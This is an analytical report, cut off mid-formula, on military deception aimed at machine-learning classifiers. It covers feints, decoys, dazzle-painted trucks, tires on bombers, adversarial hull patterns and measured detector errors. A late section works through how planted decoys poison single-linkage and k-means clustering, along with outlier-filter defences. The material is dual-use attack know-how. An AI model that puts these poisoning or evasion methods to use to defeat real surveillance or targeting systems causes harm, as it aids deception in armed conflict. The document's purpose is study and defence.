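# Deception and unfamiliar inputs as attacks on learned military classifiers

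## Military deception and the classifiers it targets

Military deception means deliberately misleading an enemy into acting, or failing to act, in a way that helps the deceiver. For most of its history, the target was a commander who learned about the battlefield from scouts, prisoners and, later, photographs. Now software often processes sensor data before any person looks at it. Some of that software consists of learned classifiers, which sort images, signals or movements into categories using rules fitted to earlier data rather than written by an engineer. An enemy who can predict how a classifier sorts its inputs can try to make it misclassify them and so mislead the commander. An enemy can also defeat a classifier unintentionally, by fielding something that the earlier data never contained.

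Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe deception as aimed at the human mind, the machines humans rely on, or both. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, goes further, arguing that the target is now the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, founded a company that develops decoys and so has a stake in the claim. However, Maurin presents the effect on classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

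### Feints, decoys and other terms

The Federation of American Scientists has noted that the 2017 version of the joint US publication on military deception has restricted distribution. Two unrestricted U.S. Army field manuals, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) and *Tactics* (2023), provide the definitions instead.

In the 2023 manual, a feint makes contact with the enemy solely to deceive them about the time or place of an attack, or both. Real troops fight, but their commander gives them a more limited objective than in an ordinary attack. A demonstration is a show of force without intended contact. It takes fewer resources than a feint, but the enemy is more likely to see through it early. The 2019 manual adds the display, a static portrayal of an activity, force or equipment for the enemy to see, and the ruse, a trick that usually involves deliberately exposing false information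 to the enemy's intelligence collection. A decoy is an object or emission meant to make the enemy mistake it for a real military asset. Decoys include artificial vehicles, false battle positions and devices that give off false electromagnetic signatures.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition used feints to try to convince Iraqi commanders that the main attack would come up the Wadi al-Batin, a dry valley on Kuwait's western border, while two corps moved west to go around the Iraqi army through open desert. *Operation Desert Deception* (Breitenbach, 1991), a US Naval War College paper, reconstructs the sequence. The 1st Cavalry Division moved to the valley in late January and let the Iraqis see it there. From 1 February the division and the artillery of VII Corps launched feints and raids against Iraqi positions, and Iraq responded by sending another armored brigade and major artillery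 units into the valley. On 20 February a brigade-sized reconnaissance met strong resistance, and the division lost three combat vehicles and had two soldiers killed. By then three Iraqi armored or mechanized divisions stood ready to meet an attack up the valley, and the main attack went around them.

It is hard to say how much of this the feint itself achieved. Iraqi generals captured by VII Corps could not believe an army had crossed that desert, where their own units had got lost whenever they exercised. They had already ruled out the western route, and Breitenbach credits the deception mainly with confirming that belief.

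The tanks and guns in the valley were real, however. A program that labeled them all correctly would have accurately reported a US armored division attacking up the Wadi al-Batin. Iraqi commanders erred in what they concluded from the attack.

In its 2019 manual, the U.S. Army calls a path along which information reaches the enemy commander a "conduit", and any point on that path that combines, condenses or slants the information a "filter". A classifier is a filter in this sense because it does all three. It may, for example, condense thousands of pixels into the word "tank". In that manual, the Army normally treats the enemy's surveillance as a conduit and not the target. In the 2023 manual, it wrote that planners normally do target surveillance assets, though the enemy commander is still the person whose decision matters.

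### Misleading the enemy or confusing the enemy

Misleading deception makes the victim sure of something false, or "especially certain and very wrong", in the words of the U.S. Army's 2019 manual. Ambiguity-increasing deception instead makes the victim unsure which of several possibilities is real, or which of many signals matters. The Army recommends misleading strong-minded commanders who accept risk, and using ambiguity against hesitant ones, who may delay until it is too late.

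*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), a War on the Rocks article by two RAND researchers, cites a familiar case of misleading, in which British planners convinced the German command that the Allies would invade France at the Pas-de-Calais and not in Normandy. As at the Wadi al-Batin, the victims were already inclined to believe it. The Allies knew from intercepted communications that Hitler and his senior advisers thought the Pas-de-Calais was the most likely landing place.

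The article focuses mainly on ambiguity. Geist and Blumenthal start from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fake examples, another learns to detect them, and each improves against the other. One such system had produced a picture that looks at first glance like the inside of a room but contains no identifiable objects. They suggest that an army could make a battlefield similarly ambiguous with decoys, fake signal traffic and careful arrangements of real hardware, until neither analysts nor software could make sense of the sensor data.

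Geist and Blumenthal also argue that the hiding side has better data. It can model its own forces completely, while the searching side must build its algorithms from noisy, incomplete and perhaps falsified observations. Programs that detect fakes need genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can withhold those or mix fakes into them. This argument is stronger than their forecast of a battlefield of nonsense, because it holds whatever technique the deceiver uses. They base the forecast on a picture and report no trial against a sensor.

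A classifier between the sensor and the commander blurs the distinction between deception that confuses and deception that misleads. An analyst can report that an image makes no sense, but many classifiers assign every input to one of their known categories. A signature meant to confuse can therefore reach the commander labeled "truck" or "launcher", with no sign that the input was confusing. The commander is then misled, perhaps without the enemy having planned it.

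### From a sensor reading to a label

A classifier computes with numbers, so a person or earlier software must first convert the sensor reading into a list of numbers, called features. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, give a clear example from the US Army Research Laboratory. They simulated three pursuers chasing an evader across a flat square, divided the square into a five-by-five grid, and counted how many time steps the evader spent in each cell. This reduced a chase of 1,000 steps to 25 numbers. They did this for 5,000 chases, 1,000 for each of five pursuing teams, and the evader's behavior fell into visibly different groups depending on which team was chasing it.

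The choice of features affected which chases could be told apart. When Sharma and colleagues used finer grids, with 400 or 10,000 cells, one of the groups merged with another. The counts also discard order, so two chases in which the evader spends the same time in the same cells give identical features, even if one is the reverse of the other. If an enemy's movements differ only in a way that the features leave out, no later stage of the classifier can recover the difference.

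A classifier usually computes a score *s*ₖ(*x*) for each category *k* from a list of features *x*, then chooses the category with the largest score as the label. Some category always has the largest score, so the classifier labels even a vehicle it has no category for.

Classification methods differ in where their scores come from. In supervised classification, people supply examples with the correct labels, such as 10,000 images each marked "tank" or "truck", and training adjusts the scoring until the classifier's labels match the ones people supplied. Most battlefield image recognition works this way.

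Unsupervised classification learns from examples that have not been labelled. Its most common form is clustering, which groups items by how similar their features are. The groups have no names, so an analyst may learn that 40 ships behave alike and still have to work out that they are fishing. Another form is anomaly detection, which sorts items only into normal and abnormal. The program computes a single score for how badly an item fits the earlier data and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. *Challenges in Vessel Behavior and Anomaly Detection (2020)*, a review of ship monitoring, uses a standard definition of the task as finding "patterns in data that do not conform to expected behavior". It separates anomalies that already have a known meaning from those that are merely odd, which may include a ship leaving the standard route.

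### Military uses of unsupervised methods

Sorting radar pulses is the clearest military use. A receiver on an aircraft or ship picks up interleaved pulses from many radars, and to identify the radars, an operator must first separate the pulses by transmitter. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, list the five measurements that usually describe a pulse: time of arrival, radio frequency, width, angle of arrival and amplitude. The main sorting techniques cluster pulses on some subset of such measurements, according to *Representation and De-interleaving of Mixtures of Hidden Markov Processes (2024)*.

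Clustering suits the task because nobody knows beforehand how many transmitters are active. A supervised classifier assigns each pulse to one of the transmitters in its training data, and Agnihotri and Kaur argue that this fails once unknown transmitters appear. For their hybrid system, they trained a network on labeled pulses to place pulses from the same transmitter close together, then used the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to group new pulses without labels. HDBSCAN forms groups where points are dense and leaves isolated points ungrouped, so stray pulses need not distort a real group.

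They tested it on synthetic data from the Alan Turing Institute's defence AI researchers, because real intercepts are mostly secret. The best version reached a modest F1 score of 0.58 over 1,849 windows of 256 pulses, with an average of about nine active transmitters per window. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here combines how much of each transmitter's signal the matching group captured with how little other signal got in. They describe difficulties with lost pulses, clutter and irregular timing, but not with one transmitter imitating another.

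A second use is analyzing ship tracks, although the published work relies on civilian data. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and surveillance centers want to know which tracks deserve a closer look. *GeoTrackNet (2019)* explains that the work is done without labels because there is no representative set of confirmed anomalies to train a supervised method. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Botts (2020) used a relative of HDBSCAN in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Anomalous Ship Behavior* to score how far a ship's behavior departs from the usual. In *STCAD*, Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026) clustered a year of national AIS data, containing billions of messages, and flagged tracks that fell into no group or that their model reconstructed poorly. A crew that wants to deceive has an advantage over a radar target because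 the crew's own transmitter supplies the data.

In 2023, IARPA, the research arm of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), began a program called HAYSTAC to model ordinary human movement and warn of departures from it, according to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023). Sensors often miss a disruptive event and pick up only the unusual movement around it. IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) describes trials in which one team inserts activity into a simulated population and other teams try to find it. The program funds both detection and evasion. Its goals are to detect 80 percent of anomalous activity and to generate activity that looks normal enough that detectors find only 10 percent of it.

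The Pentagon expects enemies to use such detectors too. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) reports on a solicitation for software that generates the phone signals of people who do not exist. According to the solicitation, adversaries track daily routines through phone data and look for deviations that reveal a visit by a senior official or preparations for a mission. The solicitation is evidence of what US officials fear, but it does not show how well either side's software works.

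### Unfamiliar inputs and manipulated inputs

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train the classifier, such as a new type of radar, or a familiar truck under snow when every training image came from summer. Such inputs can occur with or without any intent to deceive. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, using knowledge of a model to make that model err. Geist and Blumenthal use the phrase more loosely for any image that machine learning systems misidentify, but the narrower sense distinguishes attacks from ordinary mistakes.

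Poisoning happens earlier, when the enemy plants data that the algorithm will learn from or group, so that its later output is wrong. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual recounts a precedent from before learned classifiers. German forces jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere, and on 12 February 1942 three German warships broke out of Brest under cover of the jamming. A program that keeps updating what it treats as "normal" from recent data could similarly come to accept a daily disturbance as normal.

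A defender therefore has two questions about any input: whether it looks like the training data, and whether it is manipulated, meaning that an enemy has shaped it to change what the classifier or its user concludes. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four cases.

| | Not manipulated | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar in appearance** | A known tank on an ordinary march | A feint by real troops; a decoy that closely copies a known vehicle |
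| **New in appearance** | A new enemy vehicle; a known vehicle in unfamiliar terrain or weather | A known vehicle altered to look strange; a signature designed to make no sense |

The common defense against unfamiliar inputs is a novelty alarm, which scores each input and uses a threshold to flag unfamiliar ones instead of forcing them into a known class. A perfect novelty alarm would separate the rows of the table, unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but commanders worried about deception need to separate the columns, deceptive inputs from non-deceptive ones. The alarm would flag a new enemy vehicle that deceives nobody and miss a feint carried out with familiar vehicles.

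An enemy who knows about the alarm can also move inputs between the rows. False familiarity is an unfamiliar input made to score as familiar, so that no alarm sounds. For example, invented phone users could keep up an ordinary routine while a headquarters prepares a mission. False novelty is an ordinary input made to score as unfamiliar. It hides nothing by itself, but enough needless alarms use up analysts' time and may persuade them to raise the threshold or ignore the flags, which helps later attacks.

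The feint is the hardest of these cases for a classifier because better object recognition does not help. At the Wadi al-Batin, the tanks, guns and fighting were all real. The evidence that the attack had a limited purpose was far to the west, where two corps were moving through the desert. By then, Breitenbach recounts, coalition air forces had neutralized most of Iraq's means of gathering intelligence.

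## How armies try to confuse automated recognition, and what is known of the effect

Most public evidence of armies trying to mislead recognition software comes from the war in Ukraine and consists of photographs, press reports and statements by soldiers. This material usually proves that a painted truck or a dummy launcher exists. It is less reliable on what the makers intended, since few have said, and it contains almost nothing on how often classifiers made errors.

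### Tires on Russian bombers

In late August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with tires laid across its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. Ukraine had also begun to use cruise missiles with infrared seekers, which form an image of the scene near the end of the flight and compare it with a stored library. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the Russians wanted to disrupt this comparison so that a seeker would fail to recognize the bomber.

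Other observers thought the tires gave some physical protection against drones. In *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, The War Zone responded by citing the Telegram channel Fighterbomber, which had asked for light shelters or canopies over aircraft near Ukraine rather than hardened structures. This request suggests that the channel's author worried more about sensors than about blast. It is weak evidence of what the air force intended, and a layer of tires could both confuse sensors and protect against drones.

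On 13 September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told an audience at a Washington think tank that with tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as confirmation of its theory, but the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), does not confirm it. In the passage on tires, Moore named no country or missile and gave no error rate. Moore was using a "classic unclassified example" to argue that soldiers need to be able to retrain their models quickly. The remark is decent evidence that tires have made planes harder for some models to identify, but it is weak evidence of Russia's purpose and no evidence that the tires saved an aircraft.

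Moore and The War Zone were also describing different software. The War Zone described a seeker that compares an image with stored pictures, and such a seeker may not have learned anything from examples. Moore was talking about trained models that search overhead images for planes. Tires might defeat one without affecting the other.

Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside a real one covered in tires. The tires make the bomber look less like an aircraft. If both measures worked, a missile's classifier would fail to recognize the bomber and mistake an outline for an aircraft, and the missile would steer toward the outline.

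### Painted trucks in 2026

At the end of May 2026, photographs appeared online of Russian military trucks with white patterns over most of their surface, including the wheels. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks and at least two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

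The Russian army had an urgent reason to try to confuse automated recognition, because Ukraine was using drones to hunt supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) cites one open-source count of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. One of the drones was the Hornet, an American model that reportedly costs $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, its operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged first, and the drone then completes the attack by itself.

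The paint targets the drone's daylight camera. According to Newdick, it is meant to prevent the truck from being identified, or to make the identification too uncertain to lead to a strike. Russian military bloggers gave the same purpose when they posted the pictures, but the Russian army has not published an explanation.

### The dispute over the paint

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may work better than many people realize because it makes the trucks "out of distribution", unlike anything in the classifier's training images. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) adds that vision models often rely on a few specific features and fail when those features disappear. The classifier may still score a striped truck higher as "truck" than as anything else, but below the level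 at which the drone reports a find.

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy gave RFE/RL a reason why designers cannot simply make the classifier more tolerant of changes in a vehicle's appearance. Military and civilian vehicles share the roads that Ukraine attacks, and a classifier trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Designers therefore want it to accept only a narrow range of appearances, which makes it easier to move a vehicle outside that range by repainting it.

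Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, rejected the idea on 3 June. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he would have good reason to say this whether or not it was true, since admitting a problem would encourage Russia to paint more trucks.

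Even so, Kolesnyk and Humphreys may both be right. Kolesnyk was talking about whether trucks burn, which depends on search, recognition, human decision and attack, while Humphreys was talking about recognition by software. If other sensors or people make up for the software's mistakes, strikes can continue even as the classifier gets worse.

Thermal cameras are one way to make up for them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, argues in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. An engine is as warm under stripes as under plain green. United24 Media reported that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express made the same point. Newdick writes more cautiously that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially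 at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said the paint's effect also depends on how a drone combines its two kinds of camera and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature, neither of which outsiders know.

Human operators are another reason to doubt that the paint works. Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defense technology program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes strikes, but declined to discuss how Ukraine was adapting to the paint. Human approval protects against false alarms much better than against missed targets. An operator can look at the picture and refuse a strike if software flags a school bus, but may never see the picture if software fails to flag a striped truck, particularly when supervising several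 drones. Newdick likewise suggests that the paint is meant to get trucks through the automated search, before any operator is watching closely. Human control is therefore a strong objection only where people do the searching themselves.

Several Russian bloggers also doubted the paint, and unlike Kolesnyk they had no obvious interest in saying that a Russian measure fails. One channel, Two Majors, reported showing the camouflage to three general-purpose AI services, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which all recognized the truck and pointed out the camouflage. This is weak evidence about drones. A drone's software has to find a small, moving truck in a wide view rather than answer questions about a picture someone has chosen, and it probably has far less computing power than these services, which run on large remote computers. Charter 97's account of the test also doesn't state how many pictures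 were used or compare the results with those for unpainted trucks.

The paint also has drawbacks. A striped truck is easier for a person to spot than a green one, and Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Humphreys expects any one pattern to last only a short time, because Ukraine can retrain and Russia can then repaint.

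On balance, Humphreys's mechanism is credible, but the size of its effect is unknown. The effect should be greatest for a drone that searches by itself with a daylight camera, and least for one that an operator flies with a thermal camera. Measuring it would require running the same detector on matched pictures of painted and unpainted trucks and comparing the misses. Neither army has published such a test.

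### Mannequins and dummy weapons

Armies use paint and tires to try to stop software from recognizing real objects. They also use decoys, which are meant to make software or people recognize objects that are not there.

On 8 November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) described footage from Exilenova+, a Telegram channel, of mannequins in military gear at improvised positions along roads in occupied territory. The mannequins imitated the small mobile teams that shoot at drones. Ukraine had been attacking these teams since at least May. According to Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026), the aim was to make Ukraine waste ammunition on dummies. The channel's analysts called the mannequins "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves, but they were guessing from appearance.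 The mannequins could just as easily be meant to fool a human watching a video feed, and the footage does not show a drone attacking one.

A decoy reported in December was meant to fool people. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade released video of a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher, at a Russian position. In Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2 December 2026), the brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, said that after Russian guns fire, Ukrainian drone operators look for the weapon responsible. They find a launcher that is easy to see and stop looking, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better camouflage. Falin also described a damaged tank made up to look like the one that had fired, while the working tank was in a separate shelter.

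The trick would probably also work on software, although nobody in the article claims that anyone has tried it. Labeling the dummy "launcher" would be an understandable mistake for a classifier. The more damaging mistake comes afterward, when the operator or a program stops searching. Better recognition of launchers would help only if it could distinguish the dummy from a real launcher.

Russia appears to be buying decoys in quantity. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports imports of aircraft, tanks, air defense systems and other equipment worth about 110 million euros, mostly from China. The trade analysis platform Import Genius concluded from the customs code that these were plastic inflatables. Brüggmann writes that such decoys now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar, but cites no trial or success rate. If this is right,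 adding a second sensor, as Marijan and others suggested for the painted trucks, would work less well here. A thermal camera is not fooled by paint that changes only a truck's visible appearance, but it can be fooled by a decoy with its own heat source.

A decoy may have to imitate more than a vehicle's emissions. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an enemy's algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35 on its own, and that a decoy also has to reproduce the routine activity around a real aircraft. This was his judgment about advanced algorithms, and he cited no test result.

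Reports of decoys are also a biased sample. The 42nd Brigade could publish its video because its soldiers had realized that the launcher was a dummy. When a decoy works, the deceived unit records a destroyed launcher, not a decoy. Counting the decoys that Ukrainian units expose would therefore make decoys look less effective than they are. Russian claims of wasted Ukrainian drones would have the opposite bias.

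### Drones that imitate the Shahed on radar

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones into its long-range attacks. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both are small and light, but they carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back toward their source and makes the drone's echo much stronger. The echo is close enough to that of an armed Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds as the Geran, for defenders to treat the decoy as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks.

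The decoys are empty drones meant to look like armed ones on air defense radar, so that the defenders fire at them. Russia's large-scale production of them over two years suggests that its planners think they are worth buying. It does not show how often Ukrainian radar operators or software confuse the two types, and Maurin does not report a rate.

A decoy drone can also succeed without anyone misclassifying it. If we ignore missed shots and limited stocks, firing is worthwhile when the probability that a drone is armed exceeds the cost of the interceptor divided by the damage an armed drone would do. If that damage is $2 million and an interceptor costs $500,000, the defender should fire when the probability is above 25 percent. If half the drones are armed and the radar cannot distinguish them from decoys, the defender should fire at all of them, even though half the shots will be wasted.

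Cheaper interceptors change this more than better classification does. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. But Ukraine now also has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. In the same example, the Sting is worth firing if the chance that the target is armed is more than about one in 800. The defender then has little need to tell decoys from armed targets, and may spend less on the shot than Russia spent on the decoy.

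Maurin hypothesizes that a false signature works best when it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to label it as fake. Maurin also hypothesizes that even a decoy the system rejects may first take up some of the system's capacity or an analyst's time.

### The false radio call at Kotlyne

The case with the clearest observed reaction involved no classifier. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was in the command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day, but the staff did not know whether Ukraine still held it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio. On instructions, Maurin pretended to be a soldier in the trench and called the command center for help.

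Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. They began to patrol and check the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had overheard the call and sent the soldiers holding the position to look for the supposed Ukrainian. The lie had also revealed who held the trench. In later fighting, Maurin's unit pretended to hold ground in one place while evacuating survivors from another.

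This is one participant's account of a single episode, and the patrol might have come out anyway. But the timing makes Maurin's interpretation likely, and the episode involved an observable reaction, which most of the other cases lack. Maurin does not claim to have observed a similar effect on classifiers, and this caution is more believable because Maurin's decoy company would benefit from such a claim.

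People and software can respond very differently to the same deception. The Russian soldiers reacted because they understood a call for help and had a reason to check it. Software that only detects and locates radio transmissions would have correctly registered a transmitter, and perhaps placed it at the command post where Maurin was actually sitting.

### Measured effects in research

The published measurement closest to the case of the painted trucks comes from TNO, a Dutch research organization. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its performance fell substantially when they tested it on 303 photographs of real vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of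 sensor.

They then used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. This raised the detector's mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, places them accurately and names them correctly. For multispectral camouflage the gain was only 4.4 points, even after they adapted one of the editing models using real examples.

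These gains bear on Humphreys's argument, because extra training could not have helped much if foliage and netting had hidden everything that distinguishes one vehicle from another. Stein and colleagues also tried covering parts of the training vehicles with plain black bars, but realistic camouflage produced larger gains. This suggests that the detector learned more than how to handle missing parts, and that much of its trouble came from the lack of similarly camouflaged vehicles in its earlier training data.

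The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as a tank from a self-propelled howitzer, but a drone looking for a striped truck from the air must first detect the vehicle. The test also did not include dazzle paint, which increases contrast, whereas foliage and netting reduce it.

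*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) measured directly how often adversarial examples made camera detectors miss uncrewed boats. It used a hull pattern limited to printable colors. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector made a small model miss 6 of 33 boats (18 percent) and a large one miss 8 of 35 (23 percent), counting only images in which the detector had found the boat before the pattern was added. The samples are small, and a standard 95 percent interval for the first result runs from about 9 to 34 percent.

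The attack seemed to work better when the attacker knew the model, though the comparison is rough because there were so few images. Against a detector of a different design that was not used to develop the pattern, the miss rate was only 5 to 8 percent. The pattern sometimes made detectors miss the boat, but no version made one relabel it as a harmless fishing or recreational vessel. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, about as much as the pattern did, so a defender who notices more misses cannot assume that an enemy caused them.

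Neither experiment gives a figure for how well the paint on the trucks works. Whoever painted them probably knew much less about Ukraine's software than the boat researchers knew about the software they tested, which should make the paint less effective. But the paint covers nearly the whole vehicle, which may make it more effective. The experiments do show that changing a surface can cause errors large enough to matter in war, at least in research images with one camera and no operator.

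No public error rates exist for any of the measures armies have used. The table separates what observers saw from what they inferred about each measure's purpose, and includes the two experiments for comparison.

| Case | Seen | Inferred | Measured change in classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires on Russian bombers, from 2023 | Tires on the wings and fuselages of several aircraft types | Meant for image-matching missile seekers, or for physical protection | None public; Moore described difficulty without a figure |
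| False radio call at Kotlyne, January 2025 | Two soldiers and an apparent prisoner emerged within two minutes | The Russians had overheard the call and believed it | None; the call was aimed at people |
| Gerbera and Parodiya drones, since 2024 | Unarmed drones with radar lenses, used in large numbers | Meant to make air defenses waste interceptors; no specific claim about AI | None public |
| Painted Russian trucks, May–June 2026 | Striped and swirling patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks | Meant for recognition software on drones | None public |
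| Roadside mannequins, November 2026 | Dressed dummies at false air defense positions | "Likely" meant for AI-guided drones | None public |
| Dummy Kozerog launcher, December 2026 | A visible dummy at a Russian position | Meant for human drone operators | None public |
| Experiment: camouflaged vehicles, 2026 | Research photographs | Not needed | Substantial loss; training on artificial camouflage added 4.4 to 20.1 points of precision |
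| Experiment: patterned uncrewed boats, 2026 | Research images | Not needed | 6 of 33 and 8 of 35 boats missed; none relabeled as harmless |

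## How planted data mislead an algorithm that groups unlabeled data

Paint on a truck changes how software labels that truck. Clustering has a further weakness: how an item is grouped depends on the other items in the data, so an enemy who adds a few decoys or false transmissions can change how an algorithm groups real, unaltered vehicles and radars. This form of poisoning requires only a way to put something in front of the sensor, not access to the defender's computers.

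### How two common algorithms form groups

Single-linkage clustering starts with every item in its own group, then repeatedly joins the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their nearest members, however far apart the other members are. The algorithm would eventually join everything, so the analyst sets either a cutoff distance, beyond which groups stay separate, or a number of groups at which to stop.

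The analyst chooses the number of groups before running k-means. The algorithm places that many centers among the data and assigns each item to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average position of its items and reassigns the items, repeating these steps until no item changes group. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between items and their centers. Different starting positions can lead to different groups, so analysts usually run k-means several times and keep the grouping with the smallest total.

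Suppose a sensor measures one feature of six vehicles and gets 0, 1 and 2 for three of them and 6, 7 and 8 for the others. Single linkage with a cutoff of 2.5 joins neighboring values that are 1 apart but does not join 2 and 6, which are 4 apart, so it produces two groups. K-means, set to find two groups, finds the same ones, with centers at 1 and 7.

### Two decoys that erase the same distinction

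The enemy now adds one decoy that measures 4. It splits the gap of 4 into two gaps of 2, both under the cutoff, so single linkage puts all seven items in one group. Researchers call such a point a bridge. It doesn't look extreme because it lies in the middle of the data.

A decoy at 100 does not change how single linkage with that cutoff groups the real vehicles, but it makes k-means put all six in one group. With the centers at 1 and 7, k-means first assigns the decoy to the upper group, whose average jumps to 30.25. The vehicles at 6, 7 and 8 are now closer to the center at 1, so the algorithm reassigns them to the lower group. The decoy is left in a group of its own, and the other center settles at 4, the average of the six real vehicles. Even a decoy at 16 would make this grouping the one with the smallest total squared distance.

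Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, call k-means "notoriously brittle to outliers". It is brittle because it relies on averages, and *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) explains that an attacker can move an average to any chosen position with a single planted sample.

The stopping rule matters as much as the algorithm:

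| Algorithm and stopping rule | Decoy at 4 | Decoy at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage, cutoff of 2.5 | All real vehicles in one group | Real groups unchanged |
| Single linkage, stop at two groups | Real groups unchanged | All real vehicles in one group |
| K-means, two groups | Real groups unchanged | All real vehicles in one group |

Switching between a fixed distance and a fixed number of groups changes which decoys work but leaves the algorithm open to attack. If the distance is fixed, an attacker can plant points that form a bridge between two groups, so the algorithm merges them. Planted outliers work against a fixed number of groups because they can take up some of those groups and force real ones to merge.

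Outliers are the easier of the two to remove. *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) analyzes a filter for a defender who expects up to *z* outliers and whose real groups each have at least 3*z* members. The defender measures each item's distance to its 2*z*-th nearest neighbor, discards the *z* items with the largest distances, and runs k-means on the rest. In the example, *z* is 1. The decoy at 100 lies 93 from its second-nearest neighbor, while no real vehicle lies more than 2 from its own, so the filter discards the decoy and k-means recovers the two groups. The decoy at 4 lies 2 from its second-nearest neighbor, as do the real vehicles at 0, 2, 6 and 8, so the filter cannot pick it out.

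The condition about group size matters a great deal for military data. *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (2024) points out that an attacker who can plant enough points can replace the smallest group with one they choose and mislead any reasonable algorithm. The smallest groups may be the ones a commander cares about most, because an army has far fewer command vehicles and long-range radars than trucks.

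### Describing and measuring an attack

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), Biggio, Pillai and colleagues proposed that anyone testing a clustering algorithm should first write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want to hide particular items without disturbing the rest, spoil the whole grouping, or extract private information about the people in the data. The tester also specifies what the attacker knows about the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, as well as how many items the attacker can add and how far the attacker can alter them.

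They measure damage by comparing which pairs of real items share a group before and after the attack. Let *Y* be a table with one row for each real item and one column for each group, holding a 1 where the item belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product *YY*ᵀ then has a 1 for every pair of items that share a group and a 0 for every pair that do not. If *Y*′ is the same table after the attack, the distance between the two groupings is

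*d*(*Y*, *Y*′) = ‖*YY*ᵀ − *Y*′*Y*′ᵀ‖,

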